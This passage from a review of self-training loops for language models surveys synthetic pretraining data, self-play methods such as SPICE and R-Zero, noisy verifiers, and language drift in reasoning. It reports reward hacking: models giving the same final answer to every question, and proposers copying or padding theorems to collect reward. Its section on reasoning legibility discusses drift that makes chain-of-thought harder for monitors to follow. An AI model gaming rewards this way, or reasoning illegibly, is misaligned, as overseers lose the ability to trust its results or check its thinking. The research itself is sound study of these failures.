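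*It's All Training* (2026) goes furthest, using an entirely synthetic training set. The set contains almost 80 billion tokens in eight languages, all generated from 58,000 Wikipedia articles, or about 1.4 million tokens per article. Models trained on it recalled facts from those articles better than comparable open models did. This is strong evidence against the need for human wording. But people had researched and edited every source article, and the models that generated the data had learned from human text. These pretraining studies also cover only one generation of training, so they don't test what would happen if the resulting models wrote the next training set.

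### Documents as a source of questions

A self-training loop can also use human documents without having the model imitate them. In *SPICE*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025) gave a self-play model 20,000 web documents, half on mathematics and half on general subjects. As proposer, the model reads a passage and writes a question with an answer taken from it, then, as solver, it tries to answer the question without seeing the passage. The questions are multiple choice or ask for a number, an expression or a short phrase.

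The solver makes eight attempts and receives 1 for each answer that matches the proposer's. The proposer's reward depends on the solver's success rate s:

exp(−(s(1 − s) − 0.25)² / 0.02).

The proposer's reward equals 1 when half the solver's attempts succeed, about 0.37 when one in eight does, and 0.04 when all or none do. A badly formatted question earns −0.1. As the solver improves, the proposer has to write harder questions to keep its reward. Early in training, the proposer generated a question from a passage about the solar system that asked for the Moon's diameter, which the passage stated. Later, it used the same passage to generate a question about how far away a star the size of the Sun would be if a moon of a given size and distance covered it exactly.

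No program checks that the answer follows from the passage. The gate checks only the format, so if the proposer misreads a document, its mistake is treated as the correct answer. The documents make true answers more likely, but they don't guarantee that an answer is true, as an executor does.

Liu and colleagues compared this method with Absolute Zero, which uses a Python executor, and R-Zero, in which the model writes its own questions and treats its most common answer to each as correct, so nothing comes in from outside. They also tried a larger model, Qwen3-32B, as a fixed proposer with access to the same documents. The table gives average scores on seven mathematics tests and four tests of general reasoning. OctoThinker is a separate family of open models.

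| Starting model | Before self-play | R-Zero | Absolute Zero | Larger fixed proposer with documents | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 35.8 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 43.0 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 43.0 | 46.3 | 46.5 | 45.6 | 48.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 14.7 | 20.3 | 21.7 | 21.0 | 25.2 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 20.5 | 29.9 | 29.4 | 28.2 | 32.4 |

SPICE came first with all four models. The executor beat having no outside source by only 1.2 points on Qwen3-4B and 0.2 on Qwen3-8B, and it did slightly worse on OctoThinker-8B. On both 8-billion-weight models, the larger fixed proposer had documents but still scored below R-Zero, which had none. The fixed proposer's questions did not adapt to the solver, which seems to have mattered more than having documents.

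The methods also differed in their training algorithms and in the number of attempts the solver made per question, which was eight in SPICE and one in Absolute Zero. A fairer comparison is to remove only the documents from SPICE, which lowered the score on Qwen3-4B from 43.9 to 40.7. Liu and colleagues also report a version of SPICE with Absolute Zero's proposer reward, but its scores on all eleven tests are identical to Absolute Zero's. Those scores probably don't come from a separate run, so they can't be used to distinguish the effect of the reward from that of the documents.

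The range of subjects differed too. Absolute Zero trained only on Python tasks, while SPICE's documents resembled the material in the tests. The next table splits the Qwen3-4B results by subject and averages the individual test scores.

| Method | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Before self-play | 40.3 | 27.9 |
| R-Zero | 45.0 | 29.9 |
| Absolute Zero | 46.4 | 30.8 |
| SPICE, general documents only | 44.4 | 37.0 |
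| SPICE, mathematics documents only | 53.6 | 29.8 |
| SPICE, both | 50.6 | 35.0 |

The documents helped with the subjects they covered. With only general documents, SPICE did worse in mathematics than Absolute Zero, and with only mathematics documents it did slightly worse in general reasoning. If human authorship were responsible, either collection should have helped with both. The documents supplied facts the model might not have known and a wide variety of things to ask about. Training never rewarded the model for reproducing their wording, so accurate machine-written documents on the same subjects might have worked just as well, though nobody appears to have tried them.

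### An experiment that changes only the author

A clean test would need human and machine texts with the same facts, variety and style. Researchers have built parts of it for other purposes. *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026) pairs 496 news articles with a model's rewrite of each, which keeps the information nearly the same, but the study estimates how hard the texts are to read and does not train a successor model on them. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) compares human and machine continuations of biographies that share an opening. The subject is the same, but the model sees only the first few words of each biography and has to invent the rest of the person's career.

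Style is the hardest part to match. In *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025), models imitated everyday writers after being given five samples of their work. A detector classified GPT-4o's imitations of news articles as human less than 0.1% of the time. The highest rate was 54%, for Gemini 2.0 Flash's imitations of emails. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) found that most models' imitations were still clearly distinguishable from the originals. Gemini 3 Pro came closest, largely by reusing passages from the samples, and such copying would spoil an experiment on variety.

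It would be easier to make the human writing more like the machine's. An experimenter could collect records of events that happened after the model's training ended, such as local council decisions or instrument readings, and turn each into a list of facts. People and models would then write short reports from the same lists, following the same strict template. Checkers would reject any report that added or dropped a fact. The number of writers must also match, because replacing fifty journalists with one model removes fifty sets of habits even if every page is convincing. The experimenter could match one person with one model, or many people with many differently prompted models.

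Half of the human writers and half of the model writers should receive lists with deliberate errors. This gives four sets of reports, with an accurate and an inaccurate set from each kind of writer. Each set would supply the same small share of fresh text to an otherwise identical self-training loop. The loops would discard their older data each round, so that accumulation couldn't hide the differences. If human authorship protects a model, both human sets should do better than both machine sets. If contact with the world protects it, the accurate machine reports should do better than the inaccurate human ones. On the third view, all four sets should prevent collapse, but the models trained on inaccurate reports would settle on the errors.

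The experimenter would have to measure task accuracy, variety, language and values separately, because the results could differ between them. The experimenter would also need to loosen the strict template in stages, because perfectly matched human and machine reports would be the same text and no difference could appear. Letting the writers choose their own wording, then their own emphasis, then which facts to include would show at which stage human authorship starts to affect the results.

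An easier version could reuse SPICE. The experimenter would replace its 20,000 documents with machine rewrites, check that the rewrites kept the facts, and repeat the training. Because the solver never sees the documents, their style would matter much less than in ordinary training. If the scores stayed about the same, that would be good evidence that human documents help this kind of loop through their facts and subjects. It would not show whether human wording matters when a model learns to write directly from the text.

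## Is a truthful checker enough?

If contact with the world keeps a self-training loop accurate, then rewarding a solver only for answers that an executor or a proof checker confirms should work, because the solver gets no reward for agreeing with its own mistakes. Experiments mostly confirm that loops without such a reward decay. But in one study, some of them improved, and some loops with a true reward collapsed.

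### Training on the most popular answer

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), one of the methods compared with SPICE, has no outside check. It starts a proposer and a solver from the same model. The solver answers each proposed mathematics question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label. If p is the share of answers that match the label, the proposer's reward is 1 − 2|p − ½|, minus a penalty for repetitive questions. Before the penalty, the reward is highest when half the answers match. The gate keeps a question only if three to seven of its ten answers match the label. In training, the solver earns 1 for giving the label and 0 for anything else.

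With Qwen3-4B-Base, the average mathematics score rose from 42.6 to 49.1 over 45 training steps, then dropped to 46.5 by step 60. Smaller models peaked earlier, though all of them stayed above their starting scores. Meanwhile, the share of correct labels fell from 79% to 63%. The design makes this decline more likely, because the proposer's reward and the gate both favour questions to which the solver gives inconsistent answers, and a majority vote is least reliable on those.

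Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used majority voting without a proposer. They gave a 7-billion-weight model human-written mathematics problems without the answers. The model made 32 attempts at each problem, and each attempt was rewarded if its answer matched the most common one. At first the model improved about as fast as one trained on the true answers. On the hardest set, of 17,398 problems, its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, then fell steeply while its reward jumped. By then it was writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. When all the attempts at a problem give the same answer, they all get the full reward, even if the answer is wrong. This is reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

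The model may still be able to solve the problems. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a 3-billion-weight model after 846 steps of majority-vote training. The model correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, and in another problem it derived the right formula for the top speed of a wheel, but it gave 0 as its final answer to both. All its other attempts at these problems also ended in 0, so both answers received full reward.

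### Why accuracy rises and then falls

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) explains the early gains with a calculation. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model learns from automatically checked attempts.) Under a majority-vote reward, each full update multiplies the odds of the most common answer by a constant. If that constant is 2 and the answer starts with a probability of 40%, successive updates raise the probability to 57%, 73%, 84% and 91%. The team calls this sharpening, and it happens whether the answer is right or wrong. When they trained a model on 25 problems one at a time, using a related reward for confidence, its preferred answer switched between right and wrong on only three.

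If training sharpened the model's answers to each question separately, accuracy would level off, rather than collapse, at the share of questions on which the model's most likely answer was already right. Accuracy falls below that level when what the model learns on one question carries over to others, as happened with the answer 0. The number of problems therefore matters. In He and colleagues' experiments, majority-vote training on 128 problems or fewer stayed stable for 600 steps, while training on 512 or more ended in reward hacking. They suggest that training on a few problems changes the model only locally.

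In one run, researchers chose 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was nearly always wrong. The model became more confident in those wrong answers, but its scores on separate competition problems rose. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) tries to explain when majority votes can replace verification, a question it describes as unsettled.

He and colleagues tested five rewards based on agreement or confidence. With all five, accuracy rose and then fell, and even the most stable settings lasted only about 1,000 steps. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer produced very short answers, because each extra word lowers that probability. Rewarding low average uncertainty produced repetition, because repeated words are easy to predict.

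Several remedies give the training loop a fixed reference. Shafayat and colleagues took the labels from a saved copy of the original model, which kept training stable with similar accuracy. They also found that a small set of problems with known answers was enough to show when to stop training. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) reports that starting from a few easy problems with known answers made the model's later labels more accurate from round to round, whereas R-Zero's labels became less accurate.

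*Co-rewarding* (2025) instead checks for agreement across reworded versions of each question. Its labels stayed accurate in experiments where the accuracy of labels from ordinary voting fell sharply. But a model that answered 0 to every question would pass this check too, so rewording probably makes the shortcut harder to find without removing it.

Self-checking works better when checking is much easier than solving. In Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression equal to a target number, a model that can do arithmetic can check an expression it struggled to find. He et al. trained models on this puzzle, using each model's judgments of its own expressions as the reward instead of a program's. The judgments became less accurate around step 200 and then recovered, while the true success rate kept rising.

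### Seven combinations of gate and reward

These experiments changed the reward but not the check on which tasks enter training. Pu and colleagues varied both in self-play with Qwen3-4B-Base, for up to 700 steps. Their check was the two-run execution gate described earlier. With the gate off, any proposal the software could parse entered the training data.

The solver's reward came either from the executor's output or from self-consistency among its sixteen answers. The proposer's reward was one minus the solver's success rate. The software measured that success against the executor's output in some runs and against the output the proposer had claimed in others.

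The team ran seven combinations on Python and on a tiny language that was made for the experiment and new to the model. It has fifteen operators and two whole-number variables, and every valid expression gives exactly one whole number. The table shows accuracy on test tasks.

| Gate | Proposer's reward based on | Solver's reward based on | Python | Tiny language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |
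| On | executor | executor | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | executor | self-consistency | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | own claim | self-consistency | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | executor | executor | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | own claim | executor | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | executor | self-consistency | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | own claim | self-consistency | 0.007 | 0.18 |

Without the gate, the Python runs failed even though the reward was truthful. Pu and colleagues found that the training data filled with programs that have no fixed output. Python, for instance, can print a set of words in a different order each time it runs. A solver that predicts one order gets no reward if the executor printed another. The executor's result is accurate for that run, but the solver has nothing it can learn to predict. The proposer's reward also favours such programs, because the paper's formula gives the maximum reward for a task that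 the solver always fails.

This explains why the solver stopped learning, but it is a weaker explanation of why accuracy fell from 0.14 to almost zero. A reward that carries no information should leave a model's accuracy roughly unchanged, and Pu and colleagues do not explain the rest of the fall.

In the tiny language, which has no ambiguous programs, the solvers with a true reward stayed near their starting accuracy without the gate. Each score comes from 150 questions, which gives a standard error of about four points. The gains with the gate on are therefore modest evidence of learning, and the difference between 0.58 without the gate and 0.60 with it is within sampling error. The drops to 0.38 and 0.18 under self-consistency are too large to be sampling error, so a self-consistency reward can fail even when every valid task has one definite answer.

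### Moving the check from the reward to the data

With the gate on, the solver improved on Python from 0.14 to 0.67 without being rewarded for matching a true output. Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict gate is enough for stability, whatever the reward. But the gate is itself an execution check. Execution no longer determined which answers earned a reward, but it still determined which programs the solver trained on, so the solver kept its contact with the world through its training data.

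The gate shows only that a program runs and gives the same output twice, so the rest of the information about each task has to come from the model. Qwen3-4B-Base was trained on a great deal of code before self-training began, so its most common prediction for a short, well-behaved program may often be right, in which case sharpening would help.

Shafayat and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that a strict gate is enough in general. Their human-written problems had definite answers, so such a gate would have removed little, yet majority-vote training still collapsed. Pu and colleagues' runs may have been too short for a collapse to appear. At eight solver tasks per step, their 700 steps come to 5,600 tasks, while Shafayat and colleagues' model had worked through 6,400 to 9,600 problems when its accuracy peaked. Pu and colleagues also set the penalty for moving away from the original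 model ten times higher. When He and colleagues tuned that penalty and several other settings, nearly every choice changed the timing of the collapse without preventing it.

In the Python runs with the gate off and a self-consistency reward for the solver, collapse came sooner when the proposer's reward used the executor than when it used the proposer's own claims. Pu and colleagues call this surprising result the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They argue that a proposer rewarded against true outputs writes cleaner programs, on which the solver's attempts converge faster. Once all sixteen attempts agree, right or wrong, the reward is at its maximum and training no longer pushes the solver towards a different answer. The same pair of rewards did well with the gate on.

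This explanation is plausible, but Pu and colleagues also argue that agreement is easiest on ambiguous tasks, which would predict the opposite. The runs also differed only in speed in Python, where both ended near zero. In the tiny language, the executor-based proposer led to better final accuracy, 0.38 against 0.18. They report no repeat runs, so chance could explain the difference in speed.

### When the gate leaks

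Pu and colleagues next let a fixed share of the failing programs through the gate, with self-consistency rewards for the solver and own-claim rewards for the proposer. Accuracy at predicting Python outputs was 0.674 with no leak and 0.651 with a 20% leak, but only 0.004 with a 40% leak. In the training data, a 5% leak already widened the gap between the solver's agreement with itself and its true accuracy from 0.16 to 0.44, while test accuracy barely changed.

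Developers could easily miss the collapse. At a 40% leak, the model's average score on a wider set of tests was still 0.329, slightly above its starting value, even though it had almost entirely lost the skill it was practising.

The share of bad programs in the training data depends on how many the proposer writes as well as on how many the gate lets through. With a 20% leak, meaning that the gate admits one in five bad programs, they make up about 17% of those admitted if half of the proposer's programs are bad, and 64% if nine in ten are. A proposer that starts writing more bad programs therefore contaminates the data further even if the gate stays the same, which could help explain why accuracy falls so abruptly.

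The exact threshold is not reliable. In another run, the team kept the gate strict for 150 steps and then introduced a 5% leak. By step 450, accuracy was 0.420, versus 0.674 under the strict gate. But a 5% leak from the beginning had done almost no harm, with accuracy at 0.668. Either late leaks are especially damaging or results vary considerably between runs.

### Unreliable checkers on fixed tasks

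When the tasks are fixed and only the reward is unreliable, training tolerates many more errors. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives a threshold at J = 0, where J is the share of right answers the verifier accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. Right answers eventually take over if J is positive, with errors mainly slowing learning, but wrong answers take over if J is negative.

Suppose one answer in ten is right, and the verifier accepts 70% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. Most accepted answers are still wrong, so a model trained on them once would fail Feng and colleagues' condition from the previous section. But the odds of a right answer have risen by a factor of 1.4 (0.7/0.5). If each round of training reproduces the accepted answers and the verifier filters again, right answers outnumber wrong ones after seven rounds.

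Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested this kind of tolerance on 374 Python exercises. For each group of attempts the model made at an exercise, the software reversed all the test results together with a set probability. At error rates up to 20%, the model's final score was within one point of its score after training with correct results. At 30% it was about two points lower, and from 40% it dropped substantially. Because there were only 90 test problems and a few runs per setting, the true loss at 20% could be nearly three points.

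Reversing a group's results reverses the update the model makes from them, so an error rate of p multiplies the average update by 1 − 2p. At a 30% error rate, the model still learns because the average update points in the right direction, though it is only 40% of its usual size. At 50%, the average update is zero.

The pattern of errors matters as well as their number. Reversing the results of 10% of individual attempts did more damage than reversing the results of whole groups at the same rate. In a separate test, Plesner and colleagues replaced the executor with language models that predicted whether each program would pass. They ran each judge only once. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-weight judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-weight judge, compared with 0.900 for the executor. The smaller judge kept raising its scores while the programs got worse. Its mistakes were systematic,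 so the model being trained could learn to exploit them.

In the main experiment, the software drew fresh errors each time the model returned to an exercise, so a mistake on one visit didn't usually recur on the next, whereas an error in an answer key is repeated on every visit. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained a 7-billion-weight model on mathematics problems with wrong answer keys. Accuracy fell by 1.5% when a tenth of the keys were wrong and by 9.8% when all of them were. Some earlier work suggesting that models could learn almost as well from entirely wrong answers had used data in which at least 16% of those answers were right.

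Human-written answers can also be unreliable checkers. Zhu and Kang examined 600 examples from a popular dataset in which people had translated questions into database queries, and had to correct 62% of them. Models trained on the original examples were 5% to 12% less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones.

Pu and colleagues argue that self-play tolerates fewer errors than training on fixed tasks, because bad tasks also change what the proposer writes next. By their calculation, J was still 0.6 when the leak reached 40% and accuracy collapsed. But *Rate or Fate?* concerns mistakes in an otherwise truthful reward, and the runs with leaks used a self-consistency reward, which can collapse without any bad tasks. A fairer test would increase the leak gradually under a true reward. With that reward, Pu and colleagues tested only the two extremes, and accuracy was 0.71 with a strict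 gate and 0.002 with the gate off.

### When the proposer runs out of useful tasks

A strict gate and a true reward did not keep the solver improving indefinitely. In Pu and colleagues' best Python run, accuracy rose quickly for 160 steps while the proposer supplied new problems, then slowly until step 440 as the solver practised on stored ones, and then stopped rising. In a strict-gate run with self-consistency rewards, fewer than 1% of late proposals entered the training data. Loosening the gate didn't help. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding tasks from outside.

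Longer runs can produce plenty of valid tasks that teach the solver little. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* adds a guide that rates each proposed theorem. It also tested self-play without the guide, with Lean still checking every proof. Over time, more than 80% of the proposed theorems ended in a series of alternatives joined by "or", compared with fewer than 10% of the target theorems. The proposed theorems' conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the usual length. Such a statement is true if any one of its alternatives is true, so it can be very convoluted and still be provable. Without the guide, the solver had more provable theorems to practise on but proved fewer of the targets.

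The guide rates whether a proposed theorem is relevant to a target the solver has not yet proved, and whether it is stated cleanly. The projected long-run share of targets proved was 67.1% with the guide and 65.5% without it. This gain of 1.6 points is small, since the team treats differences below 1.1 points with caution. The share of targets the solver proved within eight attempts also kept rising, which is better evidence of stability than a running total.

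Showing the proposer an unsolved target mattered more than the guide did. Without targets or the guide, self-play did no better than ordinary training on the target theorems. Freezing the proposer kept it from degenerating, but the solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem the proposer wrote. The loop could also stall when the solver's attempts lost variety. Under one common training rule, they became so alike that the solver proved most theorems either every time or never. The proposer earns no reward in either case, so it stopped learning even though every proof check was correct.

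The guide was a frozen copy of the starting model, lightly trained to give ratings in the right format, but its standards came partly from people. During a long test run, the researchers read the proposed theorems and rewrote the guide's instructions to penalise the flaws they found. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) uses human judgment more directly. Its training loop, based on R-Zero, adds a few human-written examples to the proposer's prompt.

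Rewards for usefulness can also create shortcuts. In its theorem-proving experiment, *CompassPlay* replaced the hidden reference set with a theorem that the solver had already proved. The proposer could see this theorem and learned to copy it. By round 75, 96% of the eligible proposals were near-copies, many with only the names changed. Lean accepted their proofs, since renaming the parts of a theorem doesn't make it false. Reducing the reward for proposals that resembled the original suppressed the copying.

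## What a checker leaves open: language, conventions and variety

A program that checks only final answers gives the same reward to every solution that ends in the right answer, whether it is written in plain English or a private shorthand. A self-training loop can therefore keep or improve its task accuracy while the language, conventions or variety of its output changes. Researchers measured this in small translation models years before developers used such rewards on large language models.

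### Two translators and their English

In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) connected two translation models, one that turned French into English and another that turned that English into German. They first trained each model separately on translated talks, then trained the pair together on photo captions, scoring only the German and not the English. The French-to-English model received a higher reward when its English made the correct German caption more probable.

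The team measured both translations with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many of a translation's words and short phrases also appear in a human translation. The German improved from 16.30 to 24.51, while the English fell from 27.18 to 12.38. For a picture of an old man in a black jacket looking at a table, the English message began "a old teaching black watching on the table table". The other model turned it into good German about an older man in a black shirt.

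Some words acquired new meanings. In one run, the first model wrote "punk" in 15 of the 35 captions where the human version had "child", and its partner learned to read "punk" as "child". Nothing in the training data linked the two words. Any word would have earned the same reward as long as both models used it the same way.

Lee and colleagues then tried two extra rewards. In one, a language model trained on human text scored how probable each message was as English. In the other, an image scorer rated how well the message matched the photo. The table gives BLEU scores, averaged over three runs where the first model was free to change.

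| Training | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| First model frozen, second trained | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Reward for the German only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Plus image scorer | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Plus language model trained on Wikipedia text | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Plus both | 23.65 | 27.87 |
| Plus language model trained on photo captions | 25.05 | 27.66 |
| Plus caption language model and image scorer | 26.24 | 27.86 |

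The image scorer alone recovered less than two points of English, little more than the spread between runs, while the language model recovered nine. But the language model rewarded fluency rather than meaning, and the models it trained overused quotation marks, which are common in ordinary text and rare in captions. On a separate test, the share of adjectives from the human translation that also appeared in the message fell from 32% to 21% when the team added the language model, then returned to 33% when they added the image scorer too.

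Human text therefore accounted for most of the benefit in this experiment, while images helped preserve content. But the experiment doesn't separate the effect of human language from that of contact with the world, because the image scorer had learned from photos that people had captioned. Images without captions could show a child, but not that English speakers don't call a child a "punk". The link between a word and its meaning is a human convention, and the evidence for it is how people use the word.

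Keeping the English did not reduce the pair's accuracy in German. Every version with an extra reward beat the unconstrained pair, and even freezing the first model preserved about three quarters of the improvement.

In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) protected the English in the same game without using human text again after the initial training. They copied the French-to-English model and trained the copy for the German reward. They then trained the original on a batch of the copy's translations for a limited number of steps, and repeated the process. A model that imitates another only briefly picks up regular patterns more readily than quirks, so much of the copy's odd English did not pass to the original.

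German improved by 12.6 points with no loss in English, whereas ordinary joint training improved German by 11.3 points but lowered English by 10.2. When the team stopped the procedure partway and returned to ordinary training, the English deteriorated sharply, because the reward was still moving the language away from English and imitation was no longer correcting the drift.

A more obvious remedy is to keep training on human text throughout, which the same group tested in *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020). It worked until about 150,000 steps, when the English suddenly collapsed. Giving the human text more weight delayed the collapse but lowered the German score. The team suspects that the two kinds of training conflicted, because the human text came from talks while the task used captions, and because their weight changes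 began to point in opposite directions around the collapse. Imitation alone avoided the collapse, but the model was worse at predicting human sentences. Combining imitation with training on human text gave the best English. Continued training on human text therefore doesn't guarantee human-readable language if a reward pushes the model away from it.

### Reasoning in two languages

Large models now write out long reasoning before they answer, and a reward for the answer leaves that reasoning free to change. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model called R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained without first showing it any worked solutions. DeepSeek rewarded the model for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer between the right tags. The model's accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was often hard to read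 and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

DeepSeek penalised R1-Zero for moving away from a reference model, but the penalty was small, and every 400 steps the company replaced the reference with the latest version of R1-Zero. The reference changed about 25 times over 10,400 steps, so the penalty could slow a change in language but didn't tie the model to the language it started with.

For the next model, R1, DeepSeek began with a few thousand readable examples, mostly solutions written by R1-Zero. The company kept solutions with correct answers and a readable format, and human annotators rewrote some of them in a more natural, conversational style. A language model then rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. Human authorship mattered here because it shaped how R1-Zero's mathematics was explained, which the answer checker did not measure.

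DeepSeek also added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language. In a test on a smaller model, language consistency declined steadily without this reward and stayed stable with it. The reward left mathematics scores about the same and slightly lowered coding scores.

The readable style was partly a product decision. R1-Zero tended to use "we" or no pronoun, and DeepSeek preferred "I" because users find first-person reasoning more engaging. The company warns that this style may also lead users to trust the model more than they should. Readable reasoning isn't necessarily an accurate account of how the model reached its answer.

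Models may mix languages because training rewards it. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that mixing rose from 25% to 100% over successive points in a small model's training. Among answers to the same question, those with mixed-language reasoning scored higher on average, so training reinforced the mixing. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found more mixing on harder problems, while final answers mostly stayed in the user's language. A user who sees only the answers might not notice the mixing.

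In other cases, one language takes over. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) trained a 3-billion-weight Llama model on school mathematics in Ukrainian. When the reward was for accuracy alone, the share of Ukrainian words in the model's reasoning dropped almost to zero as accuracy rose, and English, which the model had seen far more of, replaced them. The reasoning was still in a stable human language, but someone who reads only Ukrainian could no longer follow it.

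A reward for staying in Ukrainian prevented the switch but noticeably reduced the gain in accuracy. The size of this loss seems to depend on the model and the task. It was small for DeepSeek, and *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites a small model in which a similar reward restored the language without reducing accuracy.

### Whether reasoning stays legible

People who want to monitor a model for bad intentions or mistakes benefit when its reasoning stays legible. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that, before outcome rewards, nearly all of a language model's training relied on data that people had written or judged. Training on such data favours readable language even if nobody asks for it, while rewarding correct answers does not.

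Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove that a reward for final answers sets no upper limit on language drift, because the model can rewrite its reasoning in any way that leaves the answers unchanged. They measure drift by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between human responses to a prompt and the model's. Training on a fixed set of examples does limit drift, because the model must keep predicting those examples. That protection is weaker in a self-training loop, where the examples may be the model's own reasoning and can drift from round to round.

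They also prove that for any cap on drift, a looser cap allows a higher maximum reward, and conclude that readable reasoning may have to be sacrificed for performance. The theorem doesn't establish that conclusion, because their measure of drift covers answers as well as reasoning. Suppose people get a question right 80% of the time. A model that gets it right 99% of the time is at a distance of about 0.43 from them, and one that errs once in a million attempts is at about 2.26. The distance keeps growing as errors become rarer, even if the model uses the same wording as the people who answered correctly.

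Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift can come from the answers alone. They reply that if a model wrote typically human reasoning and then correctly answered a problem people can't solve, its words would have changed their meaning. But a model could also write new reasoning in ordinary English, as a mathematician does with a new proof.

Their experiments are more informative about when drift happens. They trained three small models on school mathematics problems, either with a reward for correct answers or on the worked solutions that came with the problems. Then they showed other small models part of the reasoning, without the question, and had them guess the answer. Llama and Gemma's reasoning was harder for these other models to follow after training with a reward than after training on worked solutions. For Qwen there was almost no difference.

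Qwen solved about 61% of the problems before training and 79% after training with the reward. Llama went from 8% to 23% and Gemma from 3% to 12%. Sullivan and Koller infer that language drifts when a model has to find new behaviour instead of using what it already knows. Three models and one dataset can't establish this, since Qwen differs from the others in many ways. But if the inference is right, the risk is greatest on the hardest tasks, where outcome rewards are most useful. Llama and Gemma models trained by reward from different random seeds also had more trouble following each other's reasoning than those trained on worked solutions. A monitor accustomed to one run's reasoning might therefore be less reliable on another's.

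Evidence from larger models is mixed. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, collected 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models and gave weaker models progressively longer portions to continue. More accurate models tended to write reasoning that helped the weaker models less (a correlation of −0.39). GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate, ranked eleventh for helpfulness. But there were large exceptions, such as Kimi-K2-Thinking, which was among the most accurate and ranked first. The study also compared finished models from different companies, so it can't isolate the effect of outcome rewards.

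*Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025) found that individual reasoning steps became more coherent after training on verified answers, especially on problems the model had newly learned to solve. Coherent steps can still form an invalid argument. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found that extra rewards for the quality of reasoning produced more concrete steps and explicit calculations but did not preserve variety in wording.

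The strangest examples come from a few commercial models. A commenter on *the unintelligibility is ours notes on chain of thought*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes OpenAI's o3 writing "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". The commenter doubts that this is an efficient code, since it repeats words, and suggests that o3's language drifted because nothing in training kept it from changing. Sullivan and Koller, however, cite Jose's finding that removing illegible passages from models' reasoning considerably harmed their performance. Both may be right if models use some odd phrases and others are leftovers. Several other model families trained heavily on outcomes write reasoning much closer to ordinary English, so such training seems to make this language possible but not inevitable.

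### Conventions between players

A model can also follow the rules perfectly and still fail with people because it has learned different habits from theirs. The clearest case is Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players move armies and fleets simultaneously and need help from rivals to get far. In the version without messages, players can signal their intentions only through their moves.

In 2021, Anton Bakhtin and colleagues at Meta trained a Diplomacy agent from scratch by self-play. It became superhuman in a two-player version. But in the full game it learned a style of play incompatible with agents trained on human games, even though the rules scored every game correctly, as they had for AlphaZero.

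The difference comes from the number of players. In a two-player contest where one side's gain is the other's loss, a sound strategy stays sound whatever the opponent's habits. With seven players, the value of a move depends on how the others interpret it. Moving a fleet next to a neighbour may be taken as an offer of support in one group and as an attack in another. Either interpretation works if everybody shares it, just as traffic can keep to the left or the right. Self-play settles on one set of habits, which may differ from the human set because the rules don't determine which to adopt.

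In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues repaired this by anchoring the agent to human play. They first trained a model to imitate human games, which gives a probability τ(a) for each move a. The agent then chose its own probabilities, π, to maximise

expected score − λ × KL(π‖τ).

The second term is a penalty for departing from human habits, and λ sets its size. If Q(a) is the expected score after move a, the best choice is

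π(a) proportional to τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ).

Suppose people choose one move 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. If both have the same expected score, the agent keeps the 90–10 split. If the rarer move's expected score is 0.1 higher, the agent plays it 23% of the time when λ is 0.1 and 94% of the time when λ is 0.02. The agent therefore keeps the human split when the moves score equally, but can depart from it when the difference in score is large enough relative to λ.

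Agents trained only by self-play had done poorly among human players. In a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, two anchored agents had higher average scores than everyone else who played more than two games. The human games did not have to be expert play, because the agents needed them mainly to learn what other players would expect. Human data and contact with the world are nearly the same here, since the part of the world the agent has to predict is people. In a tournament against agents trained from scratch, a human anchor could be a handicap.

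### Many right answers, fewer survivors

Variety can shrink in the same way. Suppose a model solves a problem by one correct method 30% of the time, by another correct method 10% of the time, and fails otherwise. The checker gives both methods a reward of 1. In the simplest training rule, the score behind each response changes in proportion to

p × (r − J),

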